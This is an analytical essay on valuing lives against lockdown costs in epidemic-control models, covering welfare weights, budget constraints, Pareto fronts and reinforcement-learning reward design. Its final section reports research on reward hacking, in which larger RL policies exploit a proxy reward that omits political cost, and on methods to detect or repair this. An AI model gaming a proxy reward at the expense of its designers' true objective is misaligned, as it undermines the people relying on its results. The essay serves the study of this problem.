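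Adjusting the value of a death for income makes more sense when a poor country decides how much of its own money to spend on safety, because using the US value could divert money from food and schools that its people need more. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* follows this approach for 182 member states of the World Health Organization. A program dividing vaccines among countries or income groups would need a single value for everyone, because with adjusted values it would tend to send the vaccines to the rich.

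Matthew Adler and his co-authors propose replacing money values with a **social welfare function**. It estimates each person's lifetime wellbeing from income, health and length of life, then adds up the results, giving extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. In the 2023 chapter, an inequality aversion of x means a gain to someone half as well off as another person counts 2^x times as much.

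The last row of the table can serve as a rough measure of the gain to each group. If the workers are half as well off over their lives as the retirees, setting x = 1 doubles the value of protecting the workers to $846 million, which puts them first again, and setting x = 2 raises it to almost $1.7 billion. In *Fair innings?*, Adler and colleagues calculate that a moderate weight of this kind gives priority to the young and makes income irrelevant, which fits widely held views.

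Someone still has to choose x and decide how to measure wellbeing, and the measure may matter more than it seems. The 2023 chapter uses lifetime income, which ranks many older Americans low because the country was poorer when they were young. This gives more value to protecting them than a ranking by present income would.

### Who gains and who loses

Money values for reduced risk do not show who benefits, according to the Economics Observatory. In the COVID-19 pandemic, most of the benefit of closures went to older people, who were far more likely to die if infected, while younger people bore most of the cost through lost work and schooling. Hammitt warns that some people can lose heavily even if the total benefit is larger than the total cost.

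The 2023 simulation by Adler and colleagues shows how the effects of stricter lockdowns can differ between young and old and between rich and poor. It compares three policies that cut contacts during lockdowns by 50% (lenient), 70% (middling) and 90% (stringent). The stricter policies also start lockdowns earlier. Moving from the lenient to the middling policy makes younger and poorer groups worse off on average, but moving from the middling to the stringent policy benefits every group, because shorter lockdowns let the economy recover. Rich older people gain most from both changes.

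These results depend on assuming that poorer people die at higher rates and lose a larger share of their income. If death rates are equal across income groups and the costs shift towards the rich, only the youngest and poorest group loses from the first move. The model probably understates the harm to children, because its youngest age group is 15 to 24 and it measures costs in income, while pupils mainly lose education.

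Giving priority to the worst off can weaken the case for closures. In an earlier model by Maddalena Ferranna and colleagues, which the chapter summarises, adding up everyone's wellbeing equally justified losing up to 15% of GDP to avoid the pandemic's harm to health. Giving more weight to the worst off, with an inequality aversion of 2, lowered the limit to 11%. It fell because the worst off include people who die young whatever the government does, and a lockdown lowers their income without saving them. Paying for the lockdown with taxes on the rich raised the limit under every method.

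A program that counts lost wages as the cost of a closure can increase the burden on poorer people. Closing a workplace costs $80 per worker per day if that is what the workers earn, and $320 if they earn four times as much. For the same reduction in infections, the program will close the low-paid workplace first, although its workers are the least able to afford it. Using one average wage for everyone removes this incentive, but still treats the loss of $80 as equally serious for rich and poor.

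Economists often argue that a policy is worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers. In 1978, Broome accepted this test only where the compensation is actually paid. He writes in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* that economists discredited the version that doesn't require payment 70 years earlier, and that comparing people's wellbeing is unavoidable. A simulator can include compensation by adding sick pay or wage support to the available actions and scoring each group's income after it receives the money.

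### Who may set the figure

The cost assigned to a death determines whose interests give way, so it matters who chooses it. Page thinks economics offers no simple correct answer, and that in a democracy such decisions must reflect citizens' preferences. The LPE Project likewise argues that democratic decisions about the value of life deserve more consideration than economists give them.

Heinzerling and Ackerman argue that market choices are a poor substitute for a vote. They cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff, whose students opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but said they would ski there if someone built it. Their spending would have suggested support for a project they rejected as citizens. Similarly, a person might take a risky job for a small bonus and still vote for strict protection at work. But voting excludes children and many low-paid foreign workers, who may lose a great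 deal from closures. An official value of a statistical life (VSL) at least limits a government's freedom to favour its own supporters.

Setting the value before an outbreak can be fairer. Members of a parliament don't yet know whether the next disease will mainly kill children or the old, so they have less reason to favour their own group. They are also less likely to panic, but they cannot foresee all the harm a closure will do. An essay in the Cato Institute's series on pandemics defends cost-benefit analysis but argues that it should include lost liberties, for which few governments had any estimate before 2020.

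Supporters of cost-benefit analysis say that it forces officials to reveal their assumptions. This is an advantage over an unexplained decision, because critics can change a published death cost and recalculate the result. But a number can also look better supported than it is. Heinzerling and Ackerman found that the US Environmental Protection Agency had valued a case of non-fatal bladder cancer with a figure for chronic bronchitis, because nobody had estimated one for the cancer. Someone who saw only the final total would not have known this. The same can happen when researchers copy a cost list from an earlier paper, as they did for the benchmark.

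Publishing the value of a death at which the best plan changes gives the public more to judge than a single official figure does. In the invented city with two plans, suppression is better than mitigation once a death is valued at more than 50,000 closure person-days, or $10 million at $200 per day. Suppression is therefore better at the US health department's central VSL of $14.1 million, but mitigation is better at its low estimate of $6.6 million, even though 2,000 more people die under that plan.

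## Constraints and sets of trade-offs in place of a single sum

Researchers can train a program without first deciding how much weight to give a death. One way is to set a limit, such as a number of hospital beds or weeks of school closure, and have the program find the best policy it can within that limit. Another is to compute many plans that trade deaths against closures at different rates, and let people choose among them. Both methods postpone that decision, but the limit or plan people choose still implies a weight.

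### A budget of closure weeks

*Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control* (Libin, Moonens and colleagues, 2020) sets such a limit for an influenza pandemic in Great Britain. Its simulator has 379 districts linked by commuting, with four age groups in each. Every week the program opens or closes a district's schools, with a budget of two, four or six weeks of closure. Once the budget is used up, schools stay open whatever the program chooses. The reward is minus the number of new infections, so nobody has to assign a penalty to closures or deaths.

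Closures within the budget carry no penalty, so the program does best to use every week that prevents even one infection. It mainly has to learn when to close. Libin and colleagues could check its timing because their epidemics last at most 25 weeks, which leaves only 245,506 ways to close schools for up to six weeks. They tried them all in a version of the model without randomness, for ten districts with different age structures and for reproduction numbers of 1.8 and 2.4. PPO matched the best schedule in every case. The benchmark of Mai and colleagues has no such check.

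Libin and colleagues then trained one program to control 11 districts in Cornwall and Devon together, each with a six-week budget. It prevented more infections than 11 separately trained programs, especially at the lower reproduction number. They suspect that a faster epidemic leaves too little time for coordination to help.

### The cost that a limit implies

Suppose an authority wants as few deaths as possible but allows at most B closure person-days. If D(x) is the number of deaths under plan x and c(x) the number of closure person-days, the problem is:

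minimise D(x), subject to c(x) ≤ B

The standard method adds the limit to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

L = D(x) + λ (c(x) − B)

The multiplier adds λ deaths to L for each person-day of closure. If λ is too low, the plan that minimises L exceeds the budget, and if λ is too high, the plan leaves some of the budget unused. At the right value, λ is the number of deaths that one more person-day of budget would prevent, and 1/λ is the closure-to-death ratio. If more closure would save nobody, λ is zero and the limit has no effect.

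In an invented town with 20,000 pupils, each week of closure uses 100,000 person-days. The table shows the fewest deaths possible with each budget.

| Budget | Deaths | Extra person-days per extra death averted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – |
| 2 weeks | 40 | 10,000 |
| 4 weeks | 30 | 20,000 |
| 6 weeks | 26 | 50,000 |
| 8 weeks | 24 | 100,000 |

An authority that chooses six weeks accepts 50,000 person-days for each of the last four deaths averted but refuses 100,000 for each of the next two. At $200 per person-day, its choice implies a death cost between $10 million and $20 million. A program with no budget and a death cost of $14 million would also choose six weeks from this table.

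The implied cost of a death depends on how deadly the disease is. If the same infections were ten times as deadly, the last two weeks would avert 40 deaths instead of four, and the six-week budget would imply only $1 million to $2 million per death. A budget fixed before the pandemic therefore implies the lowest cost per death when the disease is most deadly. With a fixed cost per death, a deadlier disease would instead lead to longer closures. If every district has the same budget, the last week of closure may also prevent many infections in one district and few in another.

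### Limits on beds and tests

A limit can also apply at every moment of an epidemic. *Optimal control for a SIR model with limited hospitalised patients* (2024) caps the number of people infected at any time, because a fraction of them will need a hospital bed. When infections reach the cap, restrictions must stop them from rising. In the SIR model, this means holding the reproduction number at N/S (the total population divided by the number of susceptible people), which is 1.25 when 80% of people are susceptible and 1.67 when 60% are. Restrictions can therefore ease as more people become immune.

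A strict bed limit is an extreme way to set costs, because it forbids exceeding the limit by even one patient, however much closure that takes. Deaths that occur while occupancy is below the limit count only if the objective includes them. A strict limit also differs from using hospital numbers as a trigger. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* searches for the best intensive-care occupancy at which to tighten measures, but it still needs a list of costs to compare thresholds.

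*Optimizing Resource-Constrained Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (Peng and Perrault, 2026) uses the implied cost to share a fixed number of daily tests among groups of people exposed to one infected person. A central controller multiplies the true cost of a test by a number that is at least 1, and a second program uses the result when it judges how useful each test would be. If there are still too many requests, the system ranks them and carries out only the most valuable.

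Peng and Perrault report 5% to 12% better control than with earlier methods based on the same mathematics, and 20% to 30% better than with simple rules. The multiplier has no effect when there are enough tests for everyone the program would test at the true cost, just as λ is zero when a budget is slack. Even with the limit, the reward still requires a value judgement about how much weight to give a day that an uninfected person spends in quarantine, relative to a day that an infectious person spends outside it.

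### Deaths against lost output in the Paris region

Setting a limit gives only one plan. To see the alternatives, researchers can compute the Pareto front, which is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. For example, a plan with 1,000 deaths and 30 million closure person-days dominates one with 1,200 deaths and 40 million, but neither dominates a plan with 800 deaths and 50 million, because it has fewer deaths.

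*EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Rouillon and colleagues, 2020) presents a software toolbox for such comparisons and tests it on COVID-19 in the Paris region, which has 12.3 million residents. Every week for a year, the program chooses whether to impose a lockdown, with the two objectives of minimizing deaths and minimizing lost GDP. A lockdown idles half the workforce, which cuts output by about 35% in the paper's production formula. A full year of lockdown would therefore cost €150 billion, or roughly €33 per resident per day.

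They compared several ways of finding the front. The simplest trains a deep Q-learning program to minimise a weighted sum of the two costs, separately for each of 21 weights. Another trains one program that takes the weight as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. A third, an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II, keeps a population of policies, alters and combines the best ones, and needs no weights.

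Among plans with fewer than 1,000 deaths, those found by the separately trained programs lost about €20 billion less output than NSGA-II's, a difference of nearly 5% of the region's annual GDP. Above 25,000 deaths, NSGA-II's plans lost €10 billion to €15 billion less. A learned front shows only the best plans an algorithm found, and cheaper ones may exist. Someone who saw only the NSGA-II front would overestimate the cost of keeping deaths very low by about €20 billion.

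Averages can also make a policy in the middle of the front look more moderate than it is. One NSGA-II policy averages about 30,000 deaths and €40 billion in lost output. The simulator draws a slightly different epidemic for each run, and the policy leads to more than 50,000 deaths in some runs and fewer than 1,000 in others. A committee that chose this policy as a moderate option could therefore get either extreme.

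The toolbox also accepts caps on deaths and on lost output. A separate network estimates how many future weeks would exceed each cap, and the program rules out actions that would break one. With a weight that favours the economy, the program imposes no lockdown until the user adds a cap of 30,500 deaths. In another example, with caps of 15,000 deaths and €55 billion, it meets the first but exceeds the second. When no plan can satisfy both caps, somebody has to decide which one to relax, which again requires a judgement about lives and money.

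### Changing the weight in six Chinese cities

Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, designed their method for use during an outbreak. Each week it re-estimates the spread of the disease from the latest case counts. It then searches for the best policy under each of several weights and shows officials the likely range of infections and economic losses for each policy. The total cost to minimise is:

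new infections + ω × economic cost

The tests used data from six large Chinese cities between January and May 2020, with three levels of restriction. The weight ω sets how much economic loss is acceptable to avoid one infection, and it ranged from about 0.014 to 40, or about 3,000-fold. One version of the program learns simple rules, such as moving to the strictest level when the number of infectious people passes a threshold. These rules did nearly as well as a neural network and are much easier to explain to the public.

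In simulations from day 12 to day 120, the learned policies generally achieved better trade-offs between infections and economic loss than fixed rules did. The cities' actual policies were very strict in the later months, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to efforts to stop the virus from crossing borders.

The economic cost is a rough proxy. Wan and colleagues assume that the city loses 40% of its output on a day when movement is 40% below its 2019 level. This ignores work from home and counts trips that people would have cancelled anyway as losses caused by restrictions. They say they use the proxy only as an illustration, and they leave the choice among policies to a committee or to citizens.

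### Plans that no weight selects

Researchers can miss part of the front however many weights they try. The invented city from earlier could choose mitigation, with 20 million closure person-days and 2,500 deaths, or suppression, with 120 million person-days and 500 deaths. Suppose it also has a moderate plan, with 80 million person-days and 1,500 deaths. None of the three dominates another, so all are on the front. The table shows their total costs in millions of closure person-days.

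| Person-days per death | Mitigation | Moderate plan | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 95 | 125 | 135 |
| 50,000 | 145 | 155 | 145 |
| 70,000 | 195 | 185 | 155 |

The moderate plan never has the lowest total, because it beats mitigation only if a death is worth more than 60,000 person-days and beats suppression only if a death is worth less than 40,000.

This is because mitigation and suppression average 70 million person-days and 1,500 deaths, which is 10 million fewer person-days than the moderate plan for the same number of deaths. Their average total cost is therefore lower than the moderate plan's whatever cost is assigned to a death, so at least one of them must always have a lower total cost than the moderate plan. On a graph of deaths against closures, the moderate plan lies in a dent in the front, on the costlier side of a straight line between the other two plans.

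Epidemics can easily produce such dents, because a light lockdown can cost a lot and prevent few deaths. The model of Aspri and colleagues has one between no lockdown and a lockdown that keeps society 84% open. A program that minimises a weighted sum would never select a level in between, even if officials would prefer one of those levels.

Whether this is a defect depends on what people value. If a death really is worth the same number of closure days whatever the totals are, the moderate plan is a poor choice and the weighted sum is right to pass over it. But the harm may grow faster than the numbers, for example because hospitals collapse or children miss so much school that they never catch up. Suppose the harm is:

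(person-days / 120 million)² + (deaths / 2,500)²

The moderate plan then has the lowest and therefore best score, at 0.80, compared with 1.03 for mitigation and 1.04 for suppression. The moderate plan is also best under a limit of 100 million person-days, because suppression exceeds the limit and the moderate plan has the fewest deaths of the plans that remain.

Tossing a coin between mitigation and suppression would do better on average than the moderate plan, but the city would have either 2,500 deaths or 500. People who want to avoid the worst outcome therefore have good reason to prefer the moderate plan. The middle policy in the Paris study is a similar gamble.

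### Asking for an outcome

Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the method of Wan and colleagues for missing plans in dents. They use a Pareto-conditioned network, which takes a desired outcome as its input instead of a weight. It learns in a loop:

- The program runs simulated epidemics and records each week's state and action, along with the hospital admissions and lost contacts from then until the end.
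- The network learns to predict which action was taken, given the state, the weeks left and the outcome that followed.
- The retrained network runs new epidemics, and the program keeps the most useful runs for the next round of training.

A user might then set a target of 10,000 admissions and 300 lost contacts per person. Each week, the network picks an action that led to similar results before, and the program lowers the target by the admissions and lost contacts so far.

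The simulator represents Belgium as it left its first lockdown, from 4 May to the end of August 2020. It has ten age groups and separate settings for contacts at work, at school and in leisure time. The learned plans almost completely dominated 100 plans with constant restrictions, and some learned plans had over 20,000 fewer hospital admissions for the same loss of contacts. Under the strictest, each person lost more than a thousand contacts in four months.

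The results didn't always match the request. The average shortfall was equivalent to about 1,060 extra admissions in a simulator without randomness and 3,630 in one with it. (The paper prints these two numbers in the opposite order, which contradicts its own error rates.)

Two plans at the same point on the front can also have very different consequences. Some of the plans trained to limit admissions lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over. Infections rose sharply towards the end of August, but the simulation ended before most of the resulting admissions occurred. Other plans reached similar totals without starting a new wave. Reymond and colleagues warn that experts need to look at how a plan unfolds as well as its totals.

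Research on learning many trade-offs at once continues outside epidemic control. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, aims for policies that can adapt when people's preferred trade-off changes.

### A newer simulator and other diseases

Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, trained a Pareto-conditioned network on a new simulator in which the spread of disease fluctuates randomly. They fitted the simulator to COVID-19 data from many countries. In tests on six of those countries, its error in total cases ranged from 29% for the United Kingdom to 91% for the United States. The two older kinds of simulator they tried were off by factors of more than a hundred.

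The program sets closure, quarantine and vaccination on scales from 0 to 10 for 50 days. Its three objectives are to limit infections, deaths and economic impact. When set to balance them, it used moderate measures throughout, at levels below 3. When set to cut infections quickly, it started with strict measures and eased them as cases fell. When set to protect the economy, it took no measures, and infections and deaths rose sharply.

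Chen and Zilka see the moderate closure levels as a sign of realism because governments used similar ones. A simpler explanation is that the disease settings imply a reproduction number of about 1.4, so a level of about 2 is enough to stop growth. A disease with a reproduction number of 3 would need level 10.

Other settings changed the trade-off considerably:

- **Crowded cities.** Raising daily contacts from 10 to 15 more than doubled the economic cost of control, and 20 contacts nearly tripled it. With the economic cost held at its original level, peak infections were 4 and almost 16 times as high.
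- **Polio and influenza.** Controlling polio had three times the economic impact of controlling COVID-19, and influenza about half. Peak deaths were 4 times as high for polio and 60% as high for influenza. These ratios are hard to reconcile with the fatality rates in the paper (23% for polio and 0.1% for influenza, compared with about 1% for COVID-19), since the number of infections was broadly similar.
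- **Measles.** In a community of 1,000 people, an outbreak died out without restrictions when 95% were vaccinated. At 85% it persisted, and at 80% the restrictions needed to control it cost three times as much as at 85%.

Chen and Zilka say the measles result independently supports the World Health Organization's 95% vaccination target. But their settings give measles a reproduction number of 7.5, and the standard formula then gives a threshold of about 88%. The result shows how quickly costs rise below the threshold, but not where the real threshold lies.

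The economic objective is:

closure level + 5 × quarantine level × (infected / susceptible)

Chen and Zilka did not calibrate this formula to real costs. It also leaves out vaccination, so vaccinating is free and can only help. Every plan on the true front should therefore vaccinate as much as possible, which would protect about 22% of susceptible people over the 50 days. The plan that protects the economy by doing nothing is not on that front, because adding vaccination reduces infections and deaths at no extra cost.

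### Choosing a point

The main advantage of a front is that people can reject bad plans without agreeing on what a death costs. Someone who values a death at €1 million and someone who values it at €10 million should both reject a plan with more deaths and a larger economic loss than another. They will disagree only about the remaining plans.

Choosing among those plans implies a range of death costs, just as choosing a budget does. In two example runs from the Paris study, a full year of lockdown led to 3,513 deaths and €155 billion in lost output, while no lockdown led to 57,649 deaths and €1.85 billion. With only these two options, choosing lockdown would imply a death cost of at least €2.8 million. However, no single death cost is consistent with choosing a plan in a dent. In the invented city, choosing the moderate plan over mitigation implies valuing a death at more than 60,000 person-days,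 but choosing it over suppression implies valuing a death at less than 40,000.

The front also depends on how researchers measure the economic loss. Doubling every economic cost changes the labels on the axis but leaves the same plans on the front, but changing the relative cost of two measures can remove a plan. Suppose one plan closes schools for 30 million pupil-days, another closes workplaces for 20 million worker-days, and each leads to 1,000 deaths. At $80 per pupil-day and $150 per worker-day, closing schools costs $2.4 billion and dominates closing workplaces, which costs $3 billion. Adding $44 per pupil-day for lost learning raises the cost of closing schools to $3.7 billion, so the workplace plan dominates instead. A minister who saw only the finished graph wouldn't know about the dominated plan, because the front leaves it out.

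The four studies measure the loss as GDP, movement, contacts and an uncalibrated index, so their fronts can't be compared directly. The Belgian measure counts lost contacts between two susceptible people or two recovered people, but oddly not between a susceptible person and a recovered one. If 10% of every age group has recovered and the rest are susceptible, it misses 18% of the contacts lost.

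Researchers could make schooling, income and loneliness separate objectives instead of combining them. But with more objectives, a plan is less likely to be worse than another on all of them, so more plans stay on the front. Reymond and colleagues note that the front can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Officials would then have to choose from a very large set of plans, and would probably need weights or limits again to narrow it.

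## Costs left out of the reward, and weights learned from people's judgements

Weights, limits and Pareto fronts can balance only the harms that researchers have put into the objective. If lost schooling is left out, the learned policy can cause any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere, whereas with a tenth of its proper weight, the policy can cause up to ten times too much for a given gain. Leaving a harm out is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero, but it is harder to notice than a wrong weight because the list of costs contains no number for a reader to question.

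Both errors can lead to **reward hacking**, in which a program scores well on the reward it trains on (the proxy reward) but badly on the fuller objective its designers use to judge the result (the true reward). Much of the evidence on reward hacking in epidemic control comes from a single simulator.

### The simulator

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) introduced PandemicSimulator, which simulates 1,000 people hour by hour as they move between homes, schools, offices, shops and a hospital with room for 10 critical patients. Each day, the learning program can raise or lower restrictions by one stage or leave them as they are. The last column of the table shows what a day at each stage subtracts from the reward.

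| Stage | Rules | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | Sick people stay home, better hygiene, gatherings of up to 50 | 0.013 |
| 2 | Also masks, 30% less contact, gatherings of up to 25, schools and hair salons closed | 0.035 |
| 3 | As stage 2, but 50% less contact and no gatherings | 0.065 |
| 4 | As stage 3, but 70% less contact, with offices and non-food shops also closed | 0.100 |

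The program receives test results and hospital admissions, but not the number of people infected. Only 2% of people without symptoms and 30% of those with symptoms get a test each day, so these figures lag behind the epidemic and understate it.

The reward for a day is:

r = −0.4 × max((critical patients − 10) / 10, 0) − 0.1 × (stage / 4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in stage|

A day at stage 4 therefore lowers the reward as much as 2.5 critical patients beyond the hospital's capacity. Neither deaths nor patients within capacity lower it. Kompella and colleagues call the stage costs arbitrary and write that policymakers would have to use real economic costs instead.

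The learned policy did better than the best hand-made schedule tested, which goes to stage 4 once 10 people are infected, stays there for 30 days and then steps down every 10 days. The learned policy also worked in a town of 10,000 people without retraining. Both tests used the same simulator and reward as training.

### Leaving out political cost

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used this simulator to study the effects of training on faulty rewards. They tested nine faulty rewards across four tasks: COVID-19 policy, traffic control, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each faulty reward, then measured each network's true reward. In the COVID-19 task, they trained the networks with PPO, and the true reward covers health, economic and political costs.

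Leaving the political cost out of the proxy reward made larger networks do worse on the true reward, which fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size. Under-penalising the health cost did not have this effect. The larger network tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, when few people were visibly ill. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which is what the proxy reward measures, but the true reward fell because it penalises tightening when the public sees little reason for it.

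A reward can seem safe in tests with a small network but fail with a larger one that exploits it better. Better data may have a similar effect. When Pan and colleagues increased random testing in the population, the program earned about the same proxy reward but slightly less true reward.

They also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by measuring how much a policy's choices differ from those of a small trusted network. For the COVID-19 task, they paired each of six problematic policies with each of seven acceptable ones, giving 42 pairs. Their three detectors gave the problematic policy the higher warning score in 45%, 60% and 88% of the pairs; guessing would score 50%. The best of the three scored only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. One author had labelled the policies using their true reward, so the detectors are meant to flag departures from the stated objective and cannot show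 whether that objective is sensible.

### Whether early restriction is a fault

Pan and colleagues explain the political cost by the risk of public unrest if a government imposes restrictions without clear signs of infection. The formula appears in a later paper, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, which attributes it to them. If x is the share of the population that is infected, critically ill or dead, then raising restrictions by one stage when x is below 0.5% costs:

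10 × ((0.5% − x) / 0.5%)²

The cost is zero if x is 0.5% or more, or if the stage doesn't rise. The penalty for a day at stage 4 is still 0.1, so the two are easy to compare.

| Infected, critical or dead | Cost of raising by one stage | Equivalent days at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6.4 | 64 |
| 0.25% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.4% | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.5% or more | 0 | 0 |

The larger network's early restrictions may be a real fault, because people who see no illness may protest, ignore the rules or distrust the government in the next wave. In the original simulator, people comply with the rules 99% of the time whether restrictions come early or late, so a loss of trust can only appear as a term in the reward. Without that term, training does not discourage policies that would lose people's trust.

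But the early restrictions may also be good epidemic control. They led to less severe illness and fewer restrictions on average, and a government that waits for visible illness is acting on out-of-date figures. Lefèvre's 1981 result that effort should be greatest while an outbreak is small also supports acting early. A government that explains its reasons might also avoid much of the unrest.

The experiment cannot settle this, because the size of the political cost is an assumption. At 10 points per stage, going from stage 0 to stage 4 before anyone is infected carries the same penalty as 400 days of the strictest rules. If the political cost were a hundredth as large, the same move would be equivalent to four days, and tightening early might well increase the true reward.

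The formula penalises raising restrictions but not keeping them in place, so a program can stay at stage 4 for months after the last infection without any political cost. Because x includes everyone who has died so far, the political cost disappears for good once 0.5% of the population is dead.

### Why the wrong weight did no harm here

Pan and colleagues found that under-penalising health did not lower the true reward, while in the Italian experiment changing the weight on health costs turned near-elimination into near-inaction. These results need not conflict. The Italian study varied that weight 44-fold and compared the resulting plans, whereas Pan and colleagues tested one reduced weight on health, without giving its size in the text, and looked at whether the true reward fell as networks grew.

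A plan can change a great deal while the true reward hardly changes. In the invented city, mitigation and suppression can have the same total cost even though 2,000 more people die under mitigation, so comparing only total costs would not reveal the difference.

Wrong weights can also cause reward hacking. In one of the traffic tasks, penalising lane changes too little caused a sudden drop in the true reward, as leaving out the political cost did. One of the four wrong weights that Pan and colleagues tried lowered the true reward, as did three of the four rewards that left out a goal or measured it wrongly. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that missing terms are more dangerous than wrong weights.

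### Staying close to a trusted policy

If designers cannot list every harm, they can try to keep the program near behaviour they already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a "base policy", which in the pandemic task imitates government responses to COVID-19. They regard a proxy as reasonable if it tends to rise and fall with the true reward in the situations this base policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs if a program trained on the proxy then earns less true reward than the base policy. Their remedy is to maximise:

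proxy reward − λ × distance from the base policy

One way to measure the distance between the two policies is to compare the choices they make in the same situation. The other is to compare how often they reach each situation, such as stage 4 with hardly any infections. The second should work better over a long epidemic, because small differences in daily choices can add up and greatly change its course. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best setting of λ for each method.

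| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | −29.57 |
| Base policy, without further training | −12.26 |
| Proxy reward, similar choices | −12.20 |
| Proxy reward, similar situations | −10.24 |
| True reward | −2.65 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a far worse policy than the base policy, by about 17 points. Two one-stage increases with nobody infected would lose 20 points, so a few early increases could explain the whole gap. Keeping the program's choices similar to the base policy's prevented this damage but gave essentially no improvement. Keeping the situations it encountered similar achieved about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

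Even that fifth may be optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best λ using the true reward, which a designer with an incomplete reward would not have. The method also uses the base policy's actions as a guide to what matters. If governments in 2020 acted too late, a program kept close to what they did will tend to act late too.

### Correcting a reward with comparisons

Another approach is to let people's judgements fill in what the designer left out. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy reward and learn a correction to add to it. Their method repeats four steps:

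- Train a policy on the current reward.
- Run this policy and a reference policy in the simulator.
- Ask which of two runs is better, for many pairs with one run from each policy.
- Adjust the correction to fit the answers, and start again.

Many corrections to the reward would fit the same answers. The method tends to leave the reward alone where the proxy already ranks two runs correctly, and mainly lowers the reward of the worse run where the proxy ranks them wrongly. This suits the usual kind of reward hacking, in which the proxy scores bad behaviour too highly.

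In the pandemic task, the proxy reward again leaves out political cost. Every round compares each of 79 runs of one policy with each of 79 runs of the other, for 6,241 comparisons of 192-day epidemics. Over nine training runs, the method did significantly better than each of the four alternatives in at least one round, and none significantly beat it after the comparisons began. The repaired reward still worked when new programs trained on it for longer than before, whereas longer training on a faulty reward often makes the result worse.

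The method also repaired a reward with a wrong weight. In a second pandemic test, the proxy included every term, but its penalty for critical cases was 20 times too low. The true reward penalizes a day with 1% of the population critically ill as much as a day at stage 4, but under this proxy the share would have to be 20%. Repairing the proxy took fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

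No person made any of these comparisons. A formula based on the true reward produced the answers, choosing run A over run B with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−(true reward of A − true reward of B)))

If A is better by 2 points, the formula gives it an 88% chance of being chosen. If B differs only by a needless early increase that lowers its score by 10 points, A's chance is more than 99.99%. Real people are unlikely to be this consistent about political cost. In a simpler task, the method did worse when the answers were much noisier.

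Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that asking experts for so many comparisons would be "prohibitively costly". At one minute per comparison, a single round would take 104 hours. People could save much of that time by ranking the 158 runs, since the ranking would show which run they prefer in every comparison.

### Weights from imagined outcomes

EARS, the method in the 2026 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, goes further and learns a reward without running the simulator. First, two copies of the language model Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a short list of measurable quantities, such as the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules. EARS then makes up pairs of outcomes, each described by totals for these quantities over a whole epidemic, and sets the weights from judgements of which outcome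 in each pair is better. One outcome might combine few critical cases with a long strict lockdown, and the other more critical cases with looser rules. The two outcomes differ in at most two quantities to make the choice easier.

To test a learned reward, they rank 500 simulated epidemics twice, once by the learned reward and once by the true one. The score measures how closely the two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). The table gives the average scores for two versions of the true reward, with and without political cost. The "realistic" description is what a careful official might write, while the "detailed" one was written by a language model that had seen the formula.

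| Source of the reward | With political cost | Without political cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes it, realistic description | −0.37 | 0.68 |
| Language model writes it, detailed description | −0.14 | 0.58 |
| EARS, language model compares, realistic description | −0.43 | 0.74 |
| EARS, language model compares, detailed description | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| EARS, true reward compares (2,000 comparisons) | 0.73 | 0.94 |

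Asking a language model to write the reward directly failed when political cost mattered. The score was −0.08 without any description of the objective, and neither the realistic description nor the detailed one helped. EARS did no better with the realistic description, and with the detailed one it agreed with the true reward on about two thirds of pairs.

The descriptions explain part of this failure. The realistic one says that the program should be very hesitant to tighten restrictions when infections are low, but nobody could infer that one such step is as bad as 100 days of the strictest rules. The detailed one gives the relative weights but not the 0.5% threshold below which the penalty applies, so even a better language model would have to guess it.

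The scores in the last row are probably too high. The true reward can only score simulated epidemics day by day, so the researchers fitted a substitute that could compare hypothetical totals. They fitted it to the ranking of the same 500 epidemics they later used for the test.

A high score also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the learned rewards, because training in these tasks takes a lot of computation. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, reward hacking occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases. Training can push a program toward the few situations where the two rewards disagree, and a ranking of 500 ordinary runs may contain none of them.

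### Whose judgements the weights reflect

The comparisons of epidemic outcomes in these studies came from the true reward or from Gemini, not from members of the public, patients or health officials. The 2026 paper leaves a study with human judges to future work. The experiments show that a method can recover weights that somebody has already written down, but they don't show that those weights are right.

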